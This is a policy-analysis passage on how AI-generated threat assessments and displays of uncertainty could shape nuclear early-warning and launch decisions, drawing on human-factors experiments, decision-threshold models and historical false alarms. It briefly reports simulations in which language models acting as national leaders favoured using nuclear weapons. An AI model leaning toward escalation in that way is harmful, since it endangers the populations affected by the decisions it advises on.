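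### Would a leader defer to a machine?

Some writers think the danger of leaders deferring to AI is exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment". It adds that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to give up control, and that voters in a democracy would punish anyone who proposed it. It also notes that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time.

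This is a strong argument against a president letting a chatbot decide whether to launch. The finding that more confident people rely less on advice also somewhat supports it, but their confidence came from practice at the task, and no leader has practice judging real nuclear attacks.

The argument is weaker for warning. The AI had changed what Burga's participants thought, so they could follow it without going against their own judgement. A leader could be influenced in the same way and sincerely believe that the decision was independent. The leader might not even know that a machine was involved, as Shanahan feared. Kenneth Payne, who tested language models as national leaders in simulated crises, made a similar distinction in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He said that nobody was giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that AI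 was already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The rival moved from threats to limited strikes on the ally and then to large conventional attacks, which also hit the players' own satellites and early-warning radars. The players didn't know that the organizers had fixed the rival's moves in advance.

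The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups that differed only in what they knew about the rival's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other didn't know how extensive they were. The groups didn't differ significantly in how forcefully they first responded, which parts of the rival's military networks they chose to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The only significant difference was that players who didn't know the rival's capabilities chose more aggressive conventional attacks in the last round. They argued that a stronger response would make up for their lack of intelligence about the rival's AI and might persuade the rival to stop.

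CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it, and that no senior leader is likely to "cede all decisionmaking to an algorithm". The games are weak evidence for either claim. A statistical test comparing groups of about 15 would fail about four times in ten to detect a difference as large as 20 versus 60 percent on a yes-or-no choice. More importantly, the researchers never gave the players an AI adviser, so the games tested how officials respond to uncertainty about an enemy's machines, not whether they would believe their own. At the Cato Institute, Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT discussed survey experiments that did find a significant effect on the crisis decisions of US national security practitioners when either side used AI.

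Leaders may also have reasons to give machines more control than AI Frontiers predicts. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. In some versions, Russia threatened that an automated system would launch nuclear weapons if NATO crossed a stated line. Respondents sometimes found this threat more credible, or were more willing to give in to it, than when humans controlled the launch, though the results varied between surveys. A leader who wanted to frighten an enemy could therefore see an advantage in automation, even without trusting the machine's judgement.

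## Experiments on showing uncertainty instead of a single score

No published experiment appears to have compared ways of showing uncertainty during a nuclear alert. Burga varied an AI's track record but not the form of its assessment, and the CSIS crisis games varied only what players knew about a rival's AI. Such experiments are difficult partly because the relevant software is secret or doesn't exist yet, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) points out. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a June 2026 conference paper, says AI tools are entering nuclear command "with little understanding" of how they will change decisions in a crisis.

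The closest evidence comes from experiments on air defense, submarine warfare, flying and infantry combat. Like a warning crew, the participants had to interpret uncertain data, often quickly. But they encountered threats repeatedly, whereas a warning crew may never see a real attack. A display that makes people more inclined to judge something a threat could therefore improve their results in these experiments and still cause more false alarms in a warning center.

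### Radar contacts and missile-defense games

A display can show uncertainty about an object by changing its symbol. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, drew radar contacts as icons that looked more degraded, or more like a blend of two symbols, when a contact's identity was less certain. Participants could rank these icons by certainty. They then identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly, using a degraded icon, an ordinary icon with a probability beside it, or a degraded icon with a probability. Those who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

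Surprisingly, adding an exact number to the icon didn't help. Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for the Australian military, suggest that it may have overloaded people. The number also took time to read and added little, because the icon showed the same information. A second number that gave new information, such as a separate radar assessment, might have a different effect. All three displays showed uncertainty in some form, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have done worse without it.

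*Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) compared displays with and without uncertainty in a missile-defense game. Players decided whether to destroy moving objects, which could be missiles, birds or planes, before they reached a city. One display showed only the most likely label, as a solid icon. A second made the icon more or less transparent to show how uncertain that label was. A third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. In a fourth condition, players could switch between the displays. Some players also saw probabilities as numbers. According to a 2014 blog summary, *Comparing uncertainty visualizations*, the experiment had 24 participants, who were given 5 to 20 seconds for each object.

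Players did best when they could switch displays, and the numbers made little difference. When they could see probabilities in any form, they fired at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles.

Firing on weaker evidence could be reasonable. Suppose an object has a 45 percent chance of being a bird, a 40 percent chance of being a missile and a 15 percent chance of being a plane. With solid icons it would look like an ordinary bird, and a player would probably ignore it. A player who could see the 40 percent chance of a missile would have good reason to fire if losing the city was much worse than hitting a bird.

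In a nuclear alert, the same readiness to act on weaker evidence could help an officer deciding whether to open a conference call, but could be disastrous in a president deciding whether to launch. Players in the game also made the same kind of decision many times and could recover from some mistakes.

### Uncertain tracks and positions

*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that came closer to the work of a warning crew. In it, 22 experienced air traffic operators worked through an air-defense scenario with uncertain sensor data and, according to Chung and Wark, 119 targets. In such work, an expert has a few minutes to identify an object, and a late or wrong decision could have severe consequences.

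One group of operators saw the sensor data without its uncertainty. The other group's display used line thickness to show the accuracy of readings such as altitude, and a translucent circle to show where the target might be. Each track also had a quality score between 0 and 1.

The operators who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They didn't take longer or report a heavier workload, but they labelled more targets as hostile or suspect and gave targets higher priority. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty.

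The groups didn't differ significantly in correct detections, missed threats or false alarms. This is weak evidence that the display was harmless, because with about 11 people per group, only large differences would show up. Operators who apply the hostile label more often must be raising more correct alerts, more false ones or both, and the experiment was probably too small to show which. In nuclear early warning, almost all the extra alerts would be false.

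A submarine that only listens can tell the direction of a sound but not its distance, so its computers calculate several possible positions for the source. In *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2014), Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues asked submarine officers to decide when they knew a target's position well enough to fire a torpedo. Each officer used two displays, one that listed the most likely positions in a table and another that drew the possible positions on maps and plots.

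| | Maps and plots | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Shots that would have hit | 80% | 62% |
| Average time to decide | 582 seconds | 695 seconds |
| Share of remarks that showed mental effort | 27% | 31% |

The last row comes from recordings of the officers thinking aloud. Researchers counted remarks that went beyond what an officer could read from the screen, such as a mental calculation. The difference in time was not statistically significant.

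The maps helped only the officers who taught other subjects, such as navigation. With the maps, these officers hit 75 percent of the time, close to the 84 percent overall rate of the experts, who taught the relevant skills. The experts did equally well with either display. If this pattern holds for missile warning, a better display would help a president or an adviser more than an experienced crew.

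The experiment has serious weaknesses, however. Only 15 officers completed it. With two scenarios each, they should have produced 30 shots, but the paper counts 37. Even with 37 shots, a gap of at least 18 percentage points would occur by chance more than one time in five, so it is unclear why the paper reports the difference as significant. The maps also contained more information than the table, which could explain some of the benefit.

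The officers took about ten minutes to decide whether they knew enough to act, which makes their task more like a nuclear alert than a game with a few seconds per object. But they were judging where a target was, and a map can show that uncertainty naturally as an area that shrinks when better data arrive. There is no equally natural way to picture the probability that a country is under attack.

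### Confidence that changes with the situation

The best evidence that showing a system's uncertainty can improve decisions comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall. The others also received a continually updated indication of its confidence.

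Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. When their first response to the ice didn't work, they were more likely to reverse it. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. These results are important because the participants were professionals acting under pressure, and the researchers measured what they did as well as what they thought of the system.

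This experiment compared a fixed reliability rating with a confidence score that changed. It supports giving people a score for the case in front of them, but it doesn't show that a range or a list of conflicts would work better. The pilots could also tell that their response was wrong if the aircraft kept losing lift. During a nuclear alert, by contrast, people may get no further evidence until radar data arrive, and a launch can't be reversed.

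*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes an experiment with a more worrying result. Active-duty soldiers in a virtual street had to decide whether a figure in camouflage walking toward them was a friend or an enemy, while also watching for civilians in the windows. In one condition, the display drew only a box around the figure. In the others, it added a bar or a row of ten dots to show how likely the figure was to be an enemy.

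The bar and dots conveyed uncertainty by jumping between possible values ten times a second. As the figure came closer, the estimates became more accurate and varied less. The researchers expected this to improve decisions, and the dots to work best, because people often understand "three out of ten" more easily than a percentage. Neither display clearly reduced errors among the 29 soldiers in the final analysis.

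With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy, probably because they had been trained to avoid shooting their own side. The bar and dots removed this caution when the figure started far away. In those cases, 18 percent of "enemy" answers were wrong with the plain box, compared with 39 percent with the bar and 33 percent with the dots. These estimates are imprecise, with likely ranges of 6 to 34 percent for the box and 20 to 47 percent for the dots.

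Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when they couldn't see the target well. But the software's estimates were also least accurate at a distance, so the extra trust may not have been justified. A prominent threat display might similarly make warning crews less cautious at the start of an alert, when the evidence is poorest. However, the soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, while a warning crew has a few minutes to look for other evidence.

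People may also ignore the information altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations in which participants had to decide whether to shoot. The simulations suggested that people may not always consider the data an AI shows them, though most researchers assume they will consider it at least somewhat. The air-defense officer on the Vincennes likewise had the correct altitude on his console and didn't check it.

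Dreslin and Baweja summarize several newer experiments with AI systems outside the military. In a 2023 experiment by Prabhudesai and others, novices reported that they slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw how uncertain a model's predictions were. They were also less likely to over-rely on the model. Siegling found in a 2020 master's thesis that people lost less trust in an AI after it failed if it had shown its uncertainty. Showing uncertainty might therefore reduce algorithm aversion after a false alarm.

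In a 2025 experiment by Reyes and others, displaying continuous uncertainty increased trust for 58 percent of the participants who had started with a negative view of AI. Greater trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. The size and visual prominence of the display affected both trust and people's confidence in their decisions, so enlarging the display could make a warning more persuasive without making it more accurate.

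### Words, numbers and pictures

Warning crews have traditionally used words such as "medium" and "high". The main problem is that two people can use the same word for different probabilities. Suppose a crew uses "medium" for the 1 percent chance of attack that follows a satellite alarm in the invented example, and an officer takes it to mean 50 percent. If a radar that may share the satellite's error then confirms the alarm, and both combine the evidence correctly, the crew would put the probability of an attack at 9 percent and the officer at 90 percent.

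Showing probabilities as pictures instead of words may not make analysts more consistent. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) compared the two formats in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. According to Dreslin and Baweja, intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between words than between pictures, but they were inconsistent whatever the format.

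Earlier experiments by Bisantz and others were more encouraging. *Displaying Uncertainty* found that people interpreted numeric and nonnumeric formats in similar ways and performed about equally well with most of them, but that more specific information helped. The task may explain the contrast with Dhami's results, since at least part of this work involved buying stocks, whereas Dhami and colleagues studied intelligence analysis. The results suggest that, in a warning display, a precise icon may be as useful as a precise number, and that either is better than a vague word. However, the display should not be more specific than the evidence allows.

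Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2017 study by Juanchich and others, who found that people interpret a first-person phrase such as "I am certain" differently from an impersonal one such as "It is uncertain", depending on the speaker's expertise. Language models can produce either kind of phrase, so two summaries based on the same calculation might leave a commander with different impressions.

Researchers also disagree about which formats make people more cautious. Matzen, Howell and colleagues note in *Transparent Risks* that pictures of uncertainty led to more risk-averse decisions in some experiments, while text did so in others. In one experiment on wildfire evacuation, more people chose to leave when they read about the risk than when they saw it on a map, as long as they were not under time pressure.

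In a wildfire, caution usually means acting early, because an unnecessary evacuation is much less harmful than a death. In a nuclear alert, caution could mean waiting for more evidence, but a leader who fears losing the country's missiles might think it means launching them. Even if researchers agreed on which format makes people more risk-averse, they still wouldn't know whether it makes a mistaken launch less likely.

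The difficulty of the decision also seems to matter. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by Leitner and Buttenfield in which people used maps to choose sites for a conservation area and an airport. Showing uncertainty through texture or lighter colors improved the easier decision, about the conservation area, but not the one about the airport. People took about as long with these maps as with maps that didn't show uncertainty. Judging an ambiguous missile alert is more like the harder decision, although choosing a site on a map is otherwise a very different task.

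The table compares the main formats. A dash means that these sources report no result.

| Format | Main evidence | Accuracy | Speed | Reliance when the machine is wrong | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | Riveiro and colleagues | No clear difference from a display that shows it | No clear difference | – | No clear difference |
| One score | McGuirl and Sarter | Fewer stalls if the score changes with conditions | – | Pilots reverse failed responses more often if it changes | – |
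| Range of possible positions | Kirschenbaum and colleagues | More hits than with a table, for less expert officers | No clear difference | – | Slightly less mental effort |
| Distribution, sampled as a changing bar or dots | Gardony and colleagues | No clear improvement | – | Less caution about distant targets | – |
| Words | *Displaying Uncertainty* | Similar to numbers and icons | – | – | – |
| Breakdown by sensor | – | – | – | – | – |
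| Flag for missing data | – | – | – | – | – |

The last two rows are empty, although these formats would address the problems most specific to nuclear warning. A breakdown by sensor could show that a score depends on one satellite, and a flag could distinguish a radar that detected nothing from one that sent no data. Chung and Wark suggest a visual indicator for missing information, with details that appear when the user points at it, but they report no experiment testing such an indicator.

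The closest evidence on showing a breakdown by sensor comes from medicine. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment in which Schaekermann and others built an AI assistant that highlighted cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for each answer. Medical experts reviewed more of these cases than with an ordinary assistant. Their accuracy in correcting the AI's labels depended partly on how relevant its arguments were. A breakdown by sensor might likewise draw attention to a conflict between sensors, but officers would still need to know which one to believe.

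### The case for a single score

People can read one number quickly, and more information can make their decisions worse. Chung and Wark cite a 2005 experiment by Omodei and others in which participants with more detailed information performed worse but believed they had done better. The researchers thought that, under time pressure, people had spent too much effort gathering information and too little on the parts that mattered. Chung and Wark therefore advise caution about letting users move between displays. This seems to conflict with the missile-defense game, where players did best when they could switch. But the game offered only a few views of the same objects, much less to search through than a commander's full set of data.

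The other experiments give less reason to fear that showing uncertainty takes too long. Neither the air traffic operators nor the people choosing sites on a map became noticeably slower, but both groups saw the uncertainty in a display they were already looking at. Opening another screen or reading a paragraph about a model's limits would probably take more time.

People can also read a range to fit what they hope or fear. If the software reports a probability of attack between 9 and 90 percent, an officer who expects war may remember the 90 and one who doubts the alarm may remember the 9. A single score allows less of this selective reading. None of these experiments directly tested whether people read ranges this way.

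A mathematical argument also supports showing one number. If an officer must choose immediately between two actions and knows how bad each possible mistake would be, the better choice depends only on the average probability of an attack. In the earlier example, that average was 16 percent, and adding a range from 9 to 90 percent would not change the better choice.

### The case against a single score

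The mathematical argument for a single score fails when the officer can wait, call a radar site or ask for another reading. A score of 16 percent could mean that radar data hasn't arrived yet or that two sensors may share a fault, so the officer can't tell from the score whether to wait or have the equipment checked.

A single score also hides assumptions that a person may be better placed to judge, such as the prior probability of attack. Suppose the software uses a prior meant for a crisis, but an adviser knows that a diplomatic agreement reached an hour earlier makes that prior too high. If the display shows only "50 percent", the adviser can't tell whether the software has taken the agreement into account.

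*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that software for identifying targets must convey "uncertainty, ambiguity, and ignorance", and it uses Philippe Smets's version of Dempster-Shafer theory to keep the three separate. In missile warning, these could be a noisy reading, a reading that fits both a missile and a satellite launch, and a lack of evidence because a radar is out of service. Officers would need to respond to each differently, but a percentage merges all three into one figure.

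The usefulness of showing uncertainty may depend on the person's experience. Chung and Wark describe an experiment with US Marines in which greater uncertainty about an enemy's position and strength made inexperienced participants more likely to wait but didn't change how long experienced ones took to decide. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment varied the situation and not the display, but it suggests that a president with little practice might wait if the display made the uncertainty plain. Waiting could prevent a launch on a false alarm, but it could also use up the time available in a real attack.

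On balance, the experiments don't justify replacing a score with a range or a picture. They give some reason to show a score that changes with the evidence, as in the icing experiment, and they show that an uncertainty display can make people more willing to identify a threat. The strongest case for showing more than a score rests on reasoning about how a crew could use the information, which nobody has tested in a realistic nuclear alert.

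### What analysts and officials want

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports what British intelligence analysts and officials would want from an AI assessment. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people from intelligence and other government bodies, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented results from an AI classifier. The work was for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British leaders, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

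The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. In a missile alert, they might accept that software had detected a launch but doubt its conclusion that an enemy had decided to attack.

They were also more willing to trust an AI assessment when it agreed with sources they could interpret without AI. Direct sensor readings gave American officers a similar check during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

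The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, so Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information in layers. The main assessment should be clear to people without technical training, with details of the system's performance and limits available on request. They also recommend standard terms for describing AI's limitations, and guidance on when to tell leaders that an assessment used AI. They propose optional expert briefings immediately before the most important decisions.

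This approach offers a compromise between one score and a crowded display, but it may work less well in a nuclear alert. The exercise concerned election security, and the research excluded operational and tactical decisions. On Blair's timeline, a president would have little time to request technical details or attend another briefing. The officials also knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them ask for more assurance than they would in a real crisis.

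People may also prefer formats that don't help them decide. Chung and Wark report that users preferred uncertainty shown as differences in color saturation, although this format performed poorly. In another project, on forecasts of the world's water supply, government decision-makers preferred colors that gave an overview, while scientists preferred separate symbols that allowed closer analysis. Such preferences may not predict how well each group will judge an alarm, even if they reflect what it finds convenient.

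In July 2025, Dreslin and Baweja were planning to interview analysts at four American national laboratories and show them examples of AI output with different forms of uncertainty. They suggested a later controlled experiment to measure how each form affects trust, reliance and accuracy.

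## How an assessment becomes a decision under time pressure

Even a good display would help a president only indirectly, because the president will probably hear of an attack by telephone, after several people and programs have shortened the report. The table traces the invented example on a quiet day, after both sensors have reported an attack. Engineers think it is as likely that the sensors' errors are independent as that they may share a cause.

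| Stage | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Time, position and strength of each detection | – |
| Fused score | "16 percent" | The separate detections, and the range from 9 to 90 percent behind the score |
| Crew's word | "Medium", for instance | The number |
| Commander's summary | A possible attack, the available responses and a recommendation | Doubts about the equipment that never reached the commander |
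| Leader's choice | Launch or don't launch | Any remaining doubt |

Some summarizing is unavoidable, since nobody can brief a president on thousands of infrared readings. Summarizing does harm when it leaves out a detail that someone higher up needs.

After President Carter visited the Pentagon's command center, his defense secretary answered his questions in writing. Brzezinski (1978), Carter's national security adviser, summarized the answers in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* and told Carter that he need not read the details. He reported that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that the "assessed confidence" of NORAD's commander had been "no" every time. This supports Blair's account of a one-word report in which "no" is one of the choices. But Brzezinski didn't mention what caused the alarms or how long officers took to rule out an attack.

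Brzezinski's figure of seven probably reflects a much stricter definition of a false alarm, since Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 alone to assess possible threats to North America. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 such conferences and another 3,703 routine ones. Only four events went on to a Threat Assessment Conference, and no event had ever reached a Missile Attack Conference, the level that brings in the president. The president therefore had almost none of the constant practice with harmless events that duty officers had.

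The word "confidence" adds to the confusion. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in their conclusion, and note that officials often struggle to define this confidence. "Medium confidence" that an attack is under way could mean a probability of about 50 percent, or a much higher probability based on poor data.

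A lack of information can also turn into reassurance as a report moves upward. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, describe how this may have happened before Pearl Harbor. On November 26, 1941, American listeners picked up the last radio signals they attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers. Over the next 11 days, some analysts sent reports such as "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters". They may have meant only that they didn't know where the carriers were, but a reader could easily conclude that the carriers were still in Japan. The silence was evidence of a possible attack, because American officers had predicted that a force approaching Hawaii would try to avoid detection.

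New software could remove details even earlier. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe a fictional sergeant at Buckley who used to check each warning against the raw data, until a machine-learning system made those data inaccessible. Real officers made this kind of check in 1979 and 1980, when they recognized false attacks by comparing the processed warnings with direct sensor readings. Falcone and colleagues add that a person reading radar data decides whether there is a missile, whereas an algorithm might report only whether there is an attack.

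### The threshold for acting

A leader who knows the probability of an attack still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Let L1 be the loss from acting on a false alarm and L2 the loss from not acting on a real attack. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L1, and the expected loss from not acting is p × L2. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

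p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Medicine has an equivalent rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that a doctor who can get no further information should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with L2 and H with L1 gives the formula above.

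If a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the threshold for launching is a 90 percent probability of attack. In the invented example, that probability is 90.4 percent if the sensors' errors are independent and about 9 percent if they may share a cause. The first figure is just above the threshold and the second is far below it, so launching would meet the rule only in the first case.

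A small change in the losses could reverse the first answer. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the threshold rises to 90.9 percent, and an adviser following the rule would recommend against launching in both cases. An adviser who thinks a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad would need the probability of an attack to be above 99 percent before recommending a launch, so finding out whether the sensors share a fault wouldn't change their recommendation.

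People disagree about these losses, and no sensor can measure them. L2 covers only what a prompt launch would have saved, such as missiles still in their silos or the ability to send an order at all, along with any effect on deterrence. It is especially easy to overestimate because it excludes the damage from the incoming warheads, which will land whether or not the president launches. Djulbegovic and colleagues similarly define the benefit of treatment as the difference it makes to a patient who has the disease.

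An adviser who trusts the submarines to retaliate may therefore consider L2 small, while another who expects the first warheads to kill the country's leaders may consider it enormous. They could agree about every sensor reading and still disagree about whether to launch. The threshold for launching should also be higher in an attack of five missiles than in a massive one, because five missiles couldn't destroy hundreds of silos and waiting would risk less.

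The formula also helps explain why it might be wise to separate the people who assess an attack from those who plan the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended this in 1980. They had found little formal study of the question, but nobody they asked disagreed. In Blair's timeline, however, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on both the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one. If the commander recommends launching, the president may not know whether the evidence is strong or the commander simply fears the consequences of waiting.

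### When waiting is worth the risk

The threshold rule needs only one overall probability, but it assumes the leader must choose at once. A leader who can wait, have a source checked or question the model also needs to know the range of probabilities behind that overall figure.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can order a test before treating a patient. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer set out two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

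The same reasoning applies to a president who has a satellite alarm and is waiting for a report from an independent radar. Suppose again that a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as failing to launch in a real attack, and that the radar would detect 95 percent of attacks and confirm one false alarm in 1,000. The risk in waiting is that a real attack might destroy the missiles or cut off the president before the radar reports.

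| Chance that waiting would prevent a launch in a real attack | Launch without waiting only if the probability of attack is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

Even if waiting had a 50 percent chance of making a launch impossible, the president should wait for the radar unless the probability of an attack were above 94.5 percent. Below 90 percent, the president should not launch under this rule anyway, so waiting has no disadvantage. These results depend on the invented losses, and someone who set L2 higher would wait less often. They also assume that the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's. If both could make the same error, confirmation from the radar is weaker evidence and less worth waiting for.

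A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the score is 16 percent on a quiet day after both sensors have reported. Finding out whether the sensors share a fault would either raise the probability to 90 percent or lower it to 9 percent. That could change the decision of a leader whose threshold is 50 percent, but not of one whose threshold is 99 percent.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's fuller model for intelligence analysts, the answer also depends on how much notice the planned response needs. Such a model would need a lot of preparation before it could be used in a crisis. In the Pearl Harbor example, describing the carriers' possible movements would have required about 776 judgements, so Blum and Paté-Cornell replaced most of them with a simple rule.

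The model also assumes that a crisis will eventually happen, so an alert can be premature but never false. It is therefore a poor guide to nuclear launch decisions, because an attack may never come.

### The March 1980 alert

A few more minutes of tracking resolved the March 1980 alert over Soviet missile launches from the Kurile area. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time on March 14. The Threat Assessment Conference opened at 9:32 because one missile's possible landing area included part of North America. The president's emergency command plane began to roll that same minute. At 9:37, officers ended the conference after establishing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, a peninsula in the Soviet Far East.

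Odom, who joined the call within a minute, wrote that the duty officers quickly sorted out the "anomalies" in the computer displays. He thought they might have managed without the conference but were prudent to call it. He counted two missiles, whereas Hart and Goldwater later reported four. Those four were launched by a submarine as part of Soviet training, or were at least of a submarine-launched type.

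The missiles were real, so the officers needed to know where the missiles were going. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, its path is largely predictable, so further measurements narrow the area where it could land. The "fan" on the officers' screens showed them how uncertain the path was and what information they needed.

The officers also had options between launching and doing nothing. They could prepare aircraft while they waited for the tracking data, and stand them down when it arrived. Such precautions have a much lower threshold than a launch because a mistake is easier to undo, although an enemy who noticed them might become alarmed.

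Five minutes isn't always available. When a radar falsely indicated a submarine-launched missile off Oregon in October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom told Brzezinski the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### Ambiguity and worst-case rules

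Many people would rather bet on a known 50 percent chance than on an unknown chance, even when they have no reason to think the unknown chance is worse, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. A leader with this aversion may react differently to "16 percent" than to "16 percent, but possibly anywhere from 9 to 90", although the expected-loss rule gives the same answer for both.

The effect of ambiguity on a decision depends on what is ambiguous. *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) shows mathematically that an ambiguity-averse person is more inclined to choose treatment when the diagnosis is ambiguous, and less inclined when the effects of the treatment are ambiguous. By analogy, a leader might lean toward launching if it is unclear whether an attack is real, and against it if the consequences of launching are unclear. A nuclear alert involves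 both kinds of ambiguity. The analogy is imperfect because unnecessary treatment usually does limited harm, while an unnecessary launch could start a nuclear war.

One form of ambiguity aversion is a worst-case rule. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* describes an influential version that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decision-maker works out the expected result of each action under the least favorable probability that seems possible, then chooses the action with the best of these results.

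This rule could turn a decision to wait into a decision to launch. Suppose a leader thinks that failing to launch in a real attack is twice as bad as launching by mistake, so the threshold for launching is a 33 percent chance of attack. If the display shows only "16 percent", the leader will hold fire. If it shows a range from 9 to 90 percent, the worst case for launching is a 91 percent chance of a false alarm, with an expected loss of 0.91. The worst case for holding fire is a 90 percent chance of an attack, with an expected loss of 1.8, so the leader will launch.

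For another leader, showing the range could prevent a launch. Suppose this leader thinks a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as failing to launch, which sets the threshold for launching at 90 percent. If the display shows only "95 percent", the leader will launch. If it also shows a range from 60 to 99 percent, the worst case for launching is a 40 percent chance of a false alarm, with an expected loss of 3.6. The worst case for holding fire has an expected loss of 0.99, so this leader will wait.

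Ambiguity can also affect whether a leader asks for more information. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* finds that an ambiguous diagnosis makes testing more attractive to someone who would otherwise withhold treatment, and less attractive to someone who would otherwise treat. A president inclined to wait might therefore respond to a wide probability range by asking for another radar report, while one inclined to launch might see less reason to ask.

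These are theoretical results, and real officials may not follow either rule. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. This gives some support for replacing "medium" with a number. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. In a nuclear alert, people may also disagree about whether launching or waiting is the risky action.

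### The psychology of nuclear choices

The threshold rule assumes that a leader has settled views about how bad each mistake would be. Survey experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026) suggest that such views can change with how a choice is presented. In the experiments, 2,957 American adults were asked to imagine a ground war against Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Some were told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

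| Expected American deaths if the ground war continued | Supported the strike that would kill 100,000 | Supported the strike that would kill 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support for the two strikes was about the same until expected American deaths reached 8,000, even though one would kill 20 times as many civilians as the other. How much people valued saving a given number of American lives also depended on how many were at risk. Saving 8,000 soldiers won more support when it reduced expected deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000.

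Later in the survey, both groups chose between the ground war and the two strikes. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 28 to 40 percent among those who had first seen only the larger strike, but stayed at about 32 percent among those who had first seen the smaller one. The final options were identical, so the difference probably came from what each group had seen first. Some people described the smaller strike as a "bargain" because it would kill fewer people than the larger one. However, seeing the two strikes together led a few people to reject nuclear weapons altogether.

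People who agreed with at least five of eight statements that the researchers associated with punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty, were also almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who agreed with at most one. Two presidents given the same probability of attack and the same military advice might therefore choose differently.

The scenario concerned the first use of nuclear weapons to end a conventional war. It included no missile warning and no AI, and the participants were members of the public, so the percentages can't predict what a president would do during an alert. The effect of earlier options is still relevant, because a president in an alert would choose from a list that someone else had prepared.

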